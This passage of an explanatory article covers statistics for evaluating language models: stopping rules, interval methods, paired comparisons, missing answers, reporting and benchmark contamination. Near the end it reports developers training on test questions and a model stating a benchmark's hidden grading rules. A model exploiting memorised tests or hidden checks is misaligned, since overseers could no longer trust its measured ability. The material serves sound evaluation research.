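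A run without failures may also give little evidence of whether a model has improved. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts and two possible failure rates, 0.1% and 0.05%. The worse model would pass without a failure 59% of the time and the better one 77% of the time, so passing hardly distinguishes them. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec's research lab, argues that a skilled attack can provide much more evidence per attempt. In an invented example, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 random prompts without a failure at the earlier failure rates. Such an attack can help decide whether a model is safe, but it does not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

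### Stopping early

An evaluator who watches the results come in will be tempted to stop when they look clear enough. Suppose two models are equally good on the corpus, and the evaluator tests the difference after every session and stops at the first significant result. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the overall chance rises with the number of tests. It is about 8% with two equally spaced tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty.

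Stopping when the interval is narrow enough can fail too. A model with a true accuracy of 98% has a 36% chance of getting all 50 questions right in its first session. The ordinary formula then gives a standard error of zero, so the evaluator stops with a score of 100% and no apparent uncertainty. Stopping because the money has run out is harmless, as long as the results didn't affect when it ran out.

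The simplest remedy is to schedule a few checks of the results in advance and require stronger evidence at each. With checks after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 sessions, a threshold of 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

A *confidence sequence* allows the evaluator to look as often as they like. It is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build them for a model's average on a fixed set of questions. One of their methods uses bets, much like the bound on new failures that Li and colleagues developed. For each possible value of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against it:

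1. To test the value 60%, the gambler might multiply their money by 1.2 after every right answer and by 0.7 after every wrong one.
2. If the true average is 60%, the expected multiplier is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1, so the gambler has no advantage. The chance that their money ever reaches $20 is at most 1/20, however long the game lasts.
3. If the true average is 72%, the money tends to grow, and it takes roughly 95 answers to reach $20.
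4. The interval keeps every value whose gambler has not yet reached $20.

Hsu and Shekhar also tried using earlier models' results to choose each question, to make the intervals shrink faster. On some of their synthetic datasets, drawing questions uniformly at random worked better.

The guarantee requires each bet to be fair given everything that came before, and bets on single answers may not meet this condition. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read price charts, handles related questions by betting on whole independent groups instead of single answers. With fresh draws, the natural unit is the session, because its expected score is the corpus average whatever the earlier sessions contained, provided that nothing carries over between them. This fails under rotation because the questions left in a cycle depend on those already used.

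*CELEUS* (2026) draws questions without replacement from a fixed pool and scores each drawn question once. It estimates the scores of the remaining questions and concentrates its draws on those where the estimate seems least certain. In its experiments, it reached the target precision with 54–62% fewer questions than the methods it was compared with.

To make a claim about the wider population, *CELEUS* widens its interval by an amount that depends only on the size of the pool. With 500 questions and half of the 5% error allowance assigned to this step, this adds 6.6 points on each side. This worst-case figure is almost twice the 3.4 points implied by the running example's question variance, and no stopping rule can reduce it. If the corpus is a random sample from that population, an evaluator could instead bet directly on the population average using only the first answer to each question,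 though the bets would end when the 500 questions run out.

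## Calculating intervals and comparing models

After the run, the evaluator has a table with one row per answer, giving the session, the question and the score. Several standard methods can compute an interval from this table, and the intervals can differ in width by a factor of two or more. The methods differ in what they treat as random, meaning what they assume would change if someone repeated the whole evaluation.

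### Sessions or questions

Suppose a corpus has six questions, and a model always gets A to D right and always gets E and F wrong. Four sessions ask three questions each:

| Session | A | B | C | D | E | F | Session average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | | | 0 | | 67% |
| 2 | | | 1 | 1 | | 0 | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | | 1 | | | 0 | 67% |
| 4 | | 1 | | 1 | 0 | | 67% |

The four session averages are identical, so a standard error calculated from them is zero. Resampling sessions, which means repeatedly drawing four sessions with replacement from the four and recalculating the score, also gives 67% every time. A standard error of zero is correct for the model's average on these six questions, which is exactly 67%, but far too small for its average on the population of questions. The six question averages (four of 100% and two of 0%) have a standard deviation of 0.52, so the standard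 error for the population average is 0.52/√6, or 21 points. Comparing sessions cannot show how the score would change with a different six questions, because all four sessions drew on the same six.

The same happens on a larger scale in the running example. With fresh draws, the spread of the fifty session averages gives a standard error of 0.86 points, which is correct for the corpus average but less than half the 1.93 points needed for the population average.

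The next table compares the methods for the running example with session shifts of 4 points. The correct standard errors are 1.03 points for the corpus average and 2.0 for the population average.

| Method | What it treats as random | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all answers | each answer separately | 0.90 points |
| Average or resample by session | sessions | 1.03 points |
| Cluster or resample by question | questions | 1.94 points |
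| Combine the question and session variances | questions and sessions | 2.0 points |
| Resample questions and sessions together | questions and sessions | 2.4 points |

To combine the variances, the evaluator adds the squared standard errors by question and by session, then subtracts the squared pooled standard error. The subtraction is needed because the first two terms both include the chance variation in single answers. Resampling questions and sessions together counts that variation three times, so its interval is too wide.

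For the corpus average under rotation, the evaluator should treat each complete cycle as one observation, because the sessions within a cycle depend on each other. With only five cycle averages, the 95% interval should extend 2.78 standard errors each way instead of 1.96.

### Choosing what to resample

*Bootstrapping* means repeatedly resampling the data to see how much a result varies. Miller considers it unnecessary for a plain average, since a formula gives the same answer. It is more useful for scores without a simple formula.

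Engineers at the job-search company Indeed simulated a model that sorts inputs into four categories with 70% accuracy. Each of 2,000 simulated datasets had 200 inputs with five answers each, and the engineers tried several ways of resampling them:

| What each resample draws | Interval coverage rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Whole inputs, with all five answers | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Inputs, then five answers within each | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
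| Inputs, then one answer from each | 100% | 12.7 points |
| Inputs, each reduced to its most common answer | 0% | 8.9 points |

Resampling whole inputs works because each input's average over five answers already includes the chance variation between answers. Resampling answers within each input as well counts much of that variation twice. Taking the most common answer for each input fails because it measures the accuracy of a majority vote rather than of a single answer. With two categories, a model that is right 70% of the time on every input would be right 78% of the time by majority vote over three independent answers.

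The choice matters less for most tests of language models than the simulation suggests. The simulation's intraclass correlation was 0.025, so nearly all the variance came from chance in the answers. In the running example, the correlation is 0.75, and resampling answers within questions under rotation would widen the interval by only about 2.5%.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise keeps all the paraphrases of a question together when resampling. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small. With standard errors that small, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 57–76% of the time.

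### Mixed models

A mixed model estimates the effects of questions and sessions together. For right-or-wrong scores, it works like this:

1. Write the model's chance of answering question i correctly in session s as $p_{is}$, and express it as *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds can take any value, while the chance itself stays between 0 and 1.
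2. Split the log-odds into an overall level, a question effect and a session effect:

$$\log\frac{p_{is}}{1-p_{is}} = \mu + q_i + b_s$$

3. Assume that the question effects come from one bell curve centred on zero and the session effects from another. These are the *random effects*.
4. Use software to find the overall level and the widths of the two curves that make the observed table most probable.
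5. Turn the result back into a percentage. For the corpus average, take the predicted chance on each of the 500 questions and average them. For the population average, average over new questions drawn from the fitted curve.

The last step is easy to get wrong. If μ is 1.5, the model has an 82% chance of correctly answering a question of typical difficulty. But if the question effects have a standard deviation of 3, the average over all questions is about 67%, because hard questions lower the average more than easy ones raise it.

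A mixed model also pulls its estimate for each question toward the average. If the model under test answers a question once and gets it wrong, its estimated chance of success on that question falls below the average but not to zero. Statisticians call this *partial pooling* because each question's estimate draws partly on the results for the other questions.

Other fields use random effects for much the same purpose. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes how these models account for day-to-day changes in defence tests, so that results can apply beyond the few days of testing. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compares versions of Google's Gemini with random effects for nine subtests and 428 items. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt a random effect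 because the researchers ran it several times under different conditions.

Keller and colleagues also compared mixed models with simpler methods in their study of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The methods gave similar estimates of the population average on GPQA-Diamond, but the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals.

Mixed models can also point to problems in the corpus. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

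The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The model above assumes that question difficulty follows a bell curve on the log-odds scale and that a session shifts every question's log-odds by the same amount. It also treats questions as independent, so a corpus with five questions per passage needs another random effect for passages. NIST's finding applies to "well specified" models, meaning those whose assumptions fit the data. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions by comparing the fitted model's predictions with the observed results.

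### HiBayES, a Bayesian version

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's software for fitting such models with Bayesian statistics. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing which values are plausible before the test, and uses the answers to update it to a *posterior*. A 95% *credible interval* contains 95% of the posterior. Software approximates the posterior by drawing thousands of samples from it in several separate runs, and the analyst checks that these runs agree.

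Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method particularly for small tests, such as those with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. It handles several levels at once, such as repeated answers within questions, questions within topics and topics within broader domains. It moves scores for small topics towards their domain's average, which makes the scores more stable.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The HiBayES estimate is midway between the two domain scores. The pooled figure is the right one for a user whose questions come in the same mix, though Luettgau and colleagues regard it as an overestimate. The two figures are different averages, and statistical methods can't determine which one to use.

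The example also shows why the choice of prior matters. The prior for how much domains differ puts 95% of its weight on a standard deviation below 0.2 in log-odds, but the two domains were about 1.8 apart. Thousands of answers can override such a prior, but with ten answers per domain, it would pull the two scores close together.

Luettgau and colleagues analyzed results from GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the models either passed every time or failed every time. A binomial model without separate success rates for each task fits such results poorly, so they used a *beta-binomial* model, which gives each task its own rate and allows most rates to lie near 0 or 1.

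Their rule for comparing two language models is less convincing. They conclude that the models differ if the credible intervals do not overlap, and that the models perform equally well if one interval lies inside the other. But under this rule, models with intervals of 50–90% and 55–85% would be judged equal even though they could differ by 30 points. It is better to calculate the posterior distribution of the difference itself. To claim that two models are equivalent, the evaluator should first decide how small a difference is unimportant, then check that the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit.

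### Intervals from small samples

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors each way relies on the *central limit theorem*, which says that the average of many independent values approximately follows a bell curve. This approximation can fail when there are few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it in *Position* on 80,000 simulated datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with true model accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1.

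With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. For the same set-up, an exact calculation gives coverage of about 77% with ten questions and 50% with three. Bootstrapping also performed poorly, because resampling a small sample that contains no failures can never produce one.

Much of the problem comes from very high and very low scores. When accuracy is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every number of correct answers from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so in about 2% of datasets the answers are all correct or all wrong. The intervals for these datasets have no width, which accounts for most of the shortfall at 100 questions. In Indeed's simulation, which fixed accuracy at 70%, bootstrapping had no shortfall at 100 questions.

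For independent right-or-wrong scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval*, which is

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of right answers, n is their total number and z is 1.96. For 40 right answers out of 50, it runs from 67.0% to 88.8%, while the usual interval runs from 68.9% to 91.1%. For 50 out of 50, the usual interval is just 100%, but the Wilson interval starts at 92.9%. They also recommend a simple Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, which gives almost the same results.

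When the simulated questions came in related groups and samples were small, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group gave correct intervals; ordinary and clustered standard errors did not. The comparison somewhat favoured the Bayesian model because the researchers generated the data from the same model they fitted. When they also tried data that did not match the model's prior, its intervals generally still covered the true value at least as often as those from the usual method.

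The running example has 500 questions, enough for the usual approximation to work for the overall score, but a single topic may have too few. Suppose one topic has 25 questions with five answers each, an intraclass correlation of 0.75 and a score of 96%. The 125 answers carry about as much information as 31 independent ones. The usual interval then runs from 89% to 103%, although a score can't exceed 100%. Using 31 as n in the Wilson formula gives 83% to 99%. Treating all 125 answers as independent would also keep the upper limit below 100%, but it would overstate the precision.

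### Comparing models on the same questions

Testing two models on the same questions cancels much of the question variance out of the difference between their scores. Miller expresses the saving as

$$\text{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \text{Var}_{\text{unpaired}} - \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(x_A,x_B)}{n}$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two models' expected scores on a question. The saving is positive whenever the models tend to find the same questions hard.

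Suppose both models have the running example's variances, their expected scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, and each model answers every question five times under rotation. The standard error of the population difference is then √(0.32/500), or 2.5 points, without pairing and √(0.17/500), or 1.8 points, with pairing. To calculate the paired standard error, the evaluator subtracts one model's average from the other's on each question, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of questions.

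When each question is scored right or wrong, the standard error of the difference between two models can be estimated quickly from the questions that only one of them got right. If only A is right on 60 of 500 questions and only B is right on 40, the difference is 20/500, or 4 percentage points, and its standard error is approximately √(60 + 40)/500, or 2 points. Wang shows that bootstrapping gives essentially the same answer as the sign test, a much older method that uses only the number of questions each model alone got right.

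With fresh draws, the evaluator also has to decide whether both models get the same subsets. Using the same variances and correlation, the standard errors of the difference are:

| | Same subsets | Separate subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus difference, one session | 6.9 points | 8.6 points |
| Population difference, one session | 7.1 points | 8.8 points |
| Corpus difference, 50 sessions | 0.97 points | 1.22 points |
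| Population difference, 50 sessions | 1.98 points | 2.12 points |

Giving both models the same subsets helps in every case, but after fifty sessions it makes little difference to the population result because both models have answered nearly the whole corpus. The evaluator still has to match the answers by question to get the correct interval. Treating the models as if they had answered unrelated questions would give an interval of 2.7 points.

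### How large the noise is in practice

Wang used millions of scored answers to many tests to measure how much differences between models vary by chance. For most pairs with similar scores, the standard error of the paired difference was close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. By this rule, the difference between two models near 72% on 500 questions, with one answer per question, has a standard error of 2.0 points, so a gap has to exceed about 4 points to be significant. The rule is less accurate on multiple-choice tests when models score close to guessing, because the standard error is then closer to that of a difference between two independent scores.

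Most of this noise usually comes from chance in the answers. On MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from chance in the answers. The ratio was about one to six for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified. At that ratio, averaging 36 answers per question would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer per question.

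Rerunning the same questions cannot measure the error that comes from which questions were chosen. In one of Wang's invented examples, two models were each trained on a random selection of about half the questions in a 100-question test and can answer only those. If one model's training happened to include a few more of the questions, it scores higher on every rerun, although neither model is better at the subject.

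A paired interval applies to only one pair of models. If an evaluator compares every model with the same baseline, two similar models may both have wide intervals against that baseline even though the difference between them is precisely known. With 18 models there are 153 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about eight pairs would still appear to differ at the 95% level. An evaluator who searches a table for differences should therefore correct for the number of comparisons, as *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* does for its main tests.

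Software can handle much of this arithmetic. For example, the Python library *evalci* (2026) compares evaluation results, matching models by question and grouping repeated answers.

### The case for separate subsets

*CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for testing each new model on different questions. Its method arranges scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. Earlier models have complete or nearly complete rows, while each new model has answered only a fraction of the questions. The method predicts the missing scores from patterns in the table, then uses the observed scores to correct for prediction errors. This correction keeps the estimated average free of systematic error even when the predictions are poor.

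If the new models answer different questions, their answers together cover more of the table. This can improve the predictions when there are few earlier models, or when the earlier models differ too much from the new ones.

This advantage did not appear in experiments on five benchmarks. Separate and shared subsets worked equally well for estimating each new model's average and for comparing a new model with an earlier one, which had already answered the same questions. Shared subsets were clearly better for comparing two new models. The prediction method itself helped in all these cases. It needed about 45% of the questions to match a plain average of separate random draws that used 60%.

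Separate subsets are sometimes unavoidable, for instance when two organisations test different models and publish only their scores. Any questions the subsets happen to share recover part of the benefit of pairing. Two random subsets of 50 from a corpus of 500 share five questions on average, which recovers about a tenth of that benefit.

Shared subsets expose every model to the same unlucky draws, but these average out if all the models get a new shared subset in each session.

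### Refusals and unreadable answers

A random draw gives every question the same chance of being asked, but the model's behaviour affects which questions get scored. If the model refuses risky questions, or answers hard ones at such length that it never reaches a conclusion, the scored questions are no longer a random sample. Running more sessions does not correct this, because the same kinds of questions go unscored each time.

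An evaluator can bound the effect of missing answers by counting them all as wrong and then all as right. Suppose the running example has 2,375 scored answers, of which 1,710 are correct, and 125 missing ones. Accuracy on the scored answers is 72%, and the bounds are 1,710/2,500 = 68.4% and 1,835/2,500 = 73.4%. Allowing for sampling error as well, with a standard error of about 0.9 points, gives a cautious interval for the corpus average of roughly 66.7% to 75.1%.

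The limits are useful only when few answers are missing. In the LADDER results of Yin and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was missing 28 of its 2,500 planned answers, so its accuracy must lie between 81.9% and 83.0%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was missing most of its answers, the limits are 34.0% and 97.4%.

How an evaluator treats missing answers can reverse a comparison. In one test, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered biology questions under two sets of instructions. It scored 46.2% when told to reason step by step and 63.6% when told to answer directly, and the interval for the difference was far from zero. But 31% of the step-by-step answers were in the wrong format, compared with 2% of the direct ones, and all of these counted as wrong. Among correctly formatted answers alone, the scores would be about 67% and 65%. The first comparison is appropriate for a system that needs readable answers. The second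 comes closer to measuring knowledge of biology, though it still compares different sets of answers.

The evaluator can narrow the limits by having a person read a random sample of the unreadable answers. If 30 of 50 sampled answers are correct, about 75 of the 125 unreadable answers are probably correct, and the estimated score becomes 71.4%. Sampling these answers adds only about 0.35 points to the uncertainty. Refusals contain no answer to recover, so the evaluator should decide before the run whether they count as failures.

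Repeating a request is reasonable when a network fault caused the failure. Repeating it until the model gives a readable answer is riskier, because the score then covers only readable attempts. Comparing two models only on the questions both answered is also risky, since those may be the easier ones. A cautious range for the difference between their scores runs from the first model's lowest possible score minus the second's highest to the first's highest minus the second's lowest.

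### What the report has to state

Many published results give too little information for others to recalculate the interval. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, notes that AI companies often draw error bars of one standard error each way. Such bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to treat them as nearly certain to contain it. Some bars have no label. Anthropic described one set as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which doesn't specify the confidence level. If that means resampling answers to each question while keeping the questions fixed, the bars reflect only random variation in the answers. Under rotation in the running example, they would be a quarter as wide as needed for the population average.

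For a test over repeated random subsets, a reader needs to know:

- the target, either the corpus average or the population average, and a description of that population
- the corpus size and version, the subset size, the number of sessions, and whether the subsets came from fresh draws, rotation or quotas
- the dates, the model version and settings, and whether the questions in a session shared a conversation
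- the numbers of planned and scored answers, distinct questions and distinct sources, and the rule for missing answers
- how the score weights its questions, which units the interval treats as random, and the formula or resampling method
- the standard error and the interval, with its confidence level
- for comparisons, whether the models had the same subsets, and the difference with its own interval

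Miller also recommends publishing the correlation between two models' scores. With it, a reader can calculate the paired standard error from the two separate ones:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2r\,\text{SE}_A\text{SE}_B}$$

If both standard errors are 0.7 points and the correlation r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.7. A reader who isn't given r would have to treat the scores as independent, which gives 1.0.

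Publishing the answer table itself, with codes for shared sources and missing answers, is better still. The question text can stay private, because anonymous identifiers are enough to group the answers.

For the running example, with fresh draws and no sign of session shifts, a statement of the results could read: "The model scored 72.0% on 2,500 answers, with none missing, in 50 sessions that each drew 50 questions at random from a corpus of 500. The 95% interval for this corpus is 70.3% to 73.7%, calculated from session averages. The 95% interval for the wider body of questions from which the corpus was sampled is 68.2% to 75.8%, calculated with answers grouped by question."

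## Whether the corpus represents a wider domain

The wider of the two intervals in the running example, 68.2% to 75.8%, applies to a larger body of questions than the corpus itself. It is calculated as if the 500 questions in the corpus had been drawn at random from that larger body, but most corpora are made by someone writing or collecting questions that seem suitable.

A claim about chemistry, or about what hospital staff ask, concerns a *domain*, meaning all the questions to which the claim is supposed to apply. Getting from a score on random subsets to a claim about a domain takes three premises:

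1. The subsets are random draws from the corpus.
2. The corpus resembles a random draw from the domain.
3. The model handles the domain's questions as it handles the corpus's, with no advantage from having seen the corpus before.

Random subsetting supports conclusions about the corpus, but not about a wider domain. Even if an evaluator draws every subset correctly, the corpus may be unusually easy, or the model may have learned it in training.

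### Too many easy questions

Suppose half the questions in a domain are easy and half are hard, and a model correctly answers 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Its population average is 60%. Easy questions are quicker to write, so the corpus has 400 easy questions and 100 hard ones. The corpus average is then 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72%, the same as in the running example.

After fifty sessions, the interval of 68.2% to 75.8% misses the true value by more than 8 points, and 5,000 sessions only narrow it to 68.6% to 75.4%. A larger corpus with the same mix of questions gives a narrower interval that is even further from the true value, although more questions would normally help. For example, asking 5,000 questions once each gives an interval of 70.8% to 73.2%. The standard error cannot reflect the 12-point gap, because the answers give no information about how common hard questions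 are outside the corpus.

### Where the questions come from

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 43% had at least some questions written by hand, 43% reused material from existing benchmarks, and 31% had questions generated by language models. Many used more than one of these sources.

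About 39% relied at least partly on *convenience sampling*, taking whatever was readily available. Only 17% drew any of their questions at random from a defined set of tasks, and 7% drew all of them that way. To compare models, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

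A corpus chosen for convenience can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on them would not predict how well it performs on problems with larger numbers.

Using the newest questions lowers the risk that a model has already seen them, but it ties the result to the period when they were released. Zhou and colleagues used the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode as of 22 March 2026. The closest population they can define is the free problems released in the period ending that day. Their set includes all of those problems, so it is a census of that period rather than a random sample of a larger population.

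Other corpora consist of questions that earlier models got wrong. For ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, people wrote examples with a model in the loop to make the test harder than earlier ones. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a scene, uses machine-written wrong endings that earlier models often mistook for right ones.

This kind of filtering lowers scores unevenly. If an old model always gets 700 of 1,000 candidate questions right and the corpus keeps only the other 300, the old model scores 0%. A new model that also gets 700 right, but whose errors are unrelated to the old model's, scores about 70% on the corpus, even though the two models are equally good on the original 1,000 questions.

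A random draw of questions would also not establish *construct validity*, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. Of the reviewed papers, 53% offered evidence of it. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics problems, but they want a clearer argument before anyone reads its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. Drawing more school mathematics problems at random would not supply that argument.

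### Rankings under a different mix

In 2024, Ailem and colleagues tested how much benchmark results depend on the mix of questions. Using four benchmarks and up to 14 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, they changed the usual equal weighting of questions. In one version, they grouped questions with similar patterns of success and failure across models and kept one representative from each group. In others, they kept every question but gave more weight to those far from their group's representative, or to those close to it. Scores changed by up to 10%, and some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking.

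None of these weightings describes a real group of users, so the new rankings are no more correct than the old ones. But they show that the order of the models depended partly on how the questions were weighted, a choice that benchmark makers seldom explain. Weights unrelated to difficulty matter much less. On 1,000 right-or-wrong questions with a score of 80%, random weights would typically move the score by only 1.3 points. Weighting becomes a problem when a corpus has too many questions of a kind that is easy or hard for particular models.

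### Clark's argument about words

Psychologists had this dispute in the 1970s. Herbert Clark's *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) criticised the usual analysis of experiments with words. Suppose 40 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and read the nouns faster. Researchers would average each person's reading times and check whether the difference was large compared with the variation between people. If it was, they had reason to expect the same result from 40 other people reading the same words, but not from people reading other words. Yet the published conclusion was about nouns and verbs in general. Clark argued that to draw that conclusion, researchers must treat the words as a sample too.

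His remedy combines two test statistics. $F_1$ compares the effect with the variation between people, and $F_2$ compares it with the variation between words:

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

In this experiment, a statistic above about 4 is significant. If $F_1$ is 8 and $F_2$ is 5, both are significant, but min F′ is 40/13 ≈ 3.1, which is not, so the result might not hold for new people reading new words.

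An evaluator who calculates an interval for the population average from the spread of session scores makes the mistake Clark described, with sessions in place of people. In simulations by Forster and Dickinson (*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*), tests that allowed for only one source of variation gave false alarms at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. The simulations also showed that min F′ is too conservative when words differ little from one another.

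Clark's critics pointed out that researchers rarely pick words at random. Instead, they match their lists for length and frequency, or rotate the same words through every condition. *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers et al., 1999) addressed misconceptions about Clark's argument. Schuurman (2011) summarises the critics' view as being that careful matching removes most of the bias, so the ordinary test is good enough.

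Testing two models on the same questions is a form of matching, and the critics are right that it helps, but a result about 500 questions is still not a result about other questions. In the running example, such a test could reliably detect differences of at least 1.8 points on the corpus, but only differences of at least 5.2 points in the population.

### A population nobody can list

A more basic objection is that there may be no population to generalise to. Koplenig (2019) quotes the statisticians Berk and Freedman, who call random sampling "a matter of mathematical necessity" for standard errors and significance tests. In his example, a researcher picks 100 flowers at random in a rainforest. The forest contains a definite set of flowers, and each could have been picked. But nobody can list all possible chemistry questions, and two chemists could disagree about whether a question belongs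 on the list with no way to settle it. If the evaluator defines the population as whatever the 500 questions are a random sample of, the standard error describes a population invented to make the formula apply.

One reply is to define the population by the procedure that produced the corpus. If ten chemists wrote the corpus from a brief, the population can be the questions that similar chemists would write from the same brief. An evaluator can test a claim about that population by commissioning more questions. But the claim is narrower, because questions that chemists write for a test may differ from those that students or engineers ask.

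Another reply is that leaving the questions out of the standard error doesn't make the claim more modest. *The generalizability crisis* argues that psychologists routinely model people as a random sample but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly intend to generalise over them. An evaluator who says "80% accurate in chemistry" and reports only the error for the corpus average has in effect assumed that a different set of questions would have given the same score, which is harder to defend than assuming the questions were sampled at random.

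Zhou and colleagues sensibly report both intervals and call the population reading an idealisation. The wider interval is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. A gap between two models that could easily arise from random sampling is too weak to support a general claim, and even a larger gap could still result from how people built the corpus.

### Questions the model has already seen

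Even when a corpus matches its domain perfectly, scores on it can mislead if its questions were in the model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. Developers scrape a benchmark's files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss it. They may also fine-tune on similar question sets, and some deliberately include test questions to raise their scores. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies only partly solves the problem, because paraphrases, solution fragments and discussions can still point to the answer.

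Testing on repeated random subsets does not correct for questions the model has already seen. If it has seen 20% of the corpus, it has seen 20% of each subset on average. A model that gets 95% of seen questions and 60% of unseen questions right has an expected score of 67%, however many sessions the evaluator runs.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) measures leakage in four base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but have not been trained further as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then produced other questions from the same test, word for word, with the official answers. A question counted as leaked only if the whole question, its options or context, and its answer matched.

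| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| MMLU, leaked | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 78.0% | 79.9% | 80.0% | 85.2% |
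| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 76.5% | 78.6% | 75.0% | 68.6% |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when every leaked question counts as wrong. That adjustment is strict, since a model may be able to solve a question it has memorised. The published figures imply that ERNIE got about 92% of the leaked GSM8K questions right and about 86% of the rest. On OpenBookQA, the figures are about 99% and 97%. Leakage may therefore have added much less to ERNIE's score than the fall to last place suggests. This comparison is also imperfect, because ERNIE may have trained on questions that it did not write out.

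Models can also learn a test's hidden grading rules. The same researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, without mentioning vocal ranges. When they asked it to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving 63 tasks from the same benchmark, it stated apparent hidden rules on nine, and its predecessor did so on one. An automatic judge made these counts, so they are less certain than the word-for-word matches.

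### How much exposure changes a score

Finding a question in the training data does not show how much that exposure raised the model's score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures the effect by controlling which answers a model sees in training. It uses 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one from the task itself. For each programming language, Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. Each task therefore had one version that had seen its answer and one that had not, so the effect cannot be explained by the leaked tasks being easier.

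Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The gain was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and still 2.8 to 5.6 points when he also changed the names and structure of the data. Rewording a corpus is therefore not enough to remove the effect of exposure.

The size of the gains would not carry over to an ordinary test, because a good model can solve many ordinary questions without a leaked answer, whereas Singh's tasks are impossible without one. The gains also depend on how strongly he applied the extra training, which he set separately for each model and language.

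Changing the questions more deeply gives a rougher check on real models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a test on 89 software tasks, both in their familiar form and with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop could be because the changes made the tasks harder. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which paraphrased benchmark questions, concludes that benchmarks compare models reasonably well but overestimate the models' absolute ability.

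### Tests that developers cannot see

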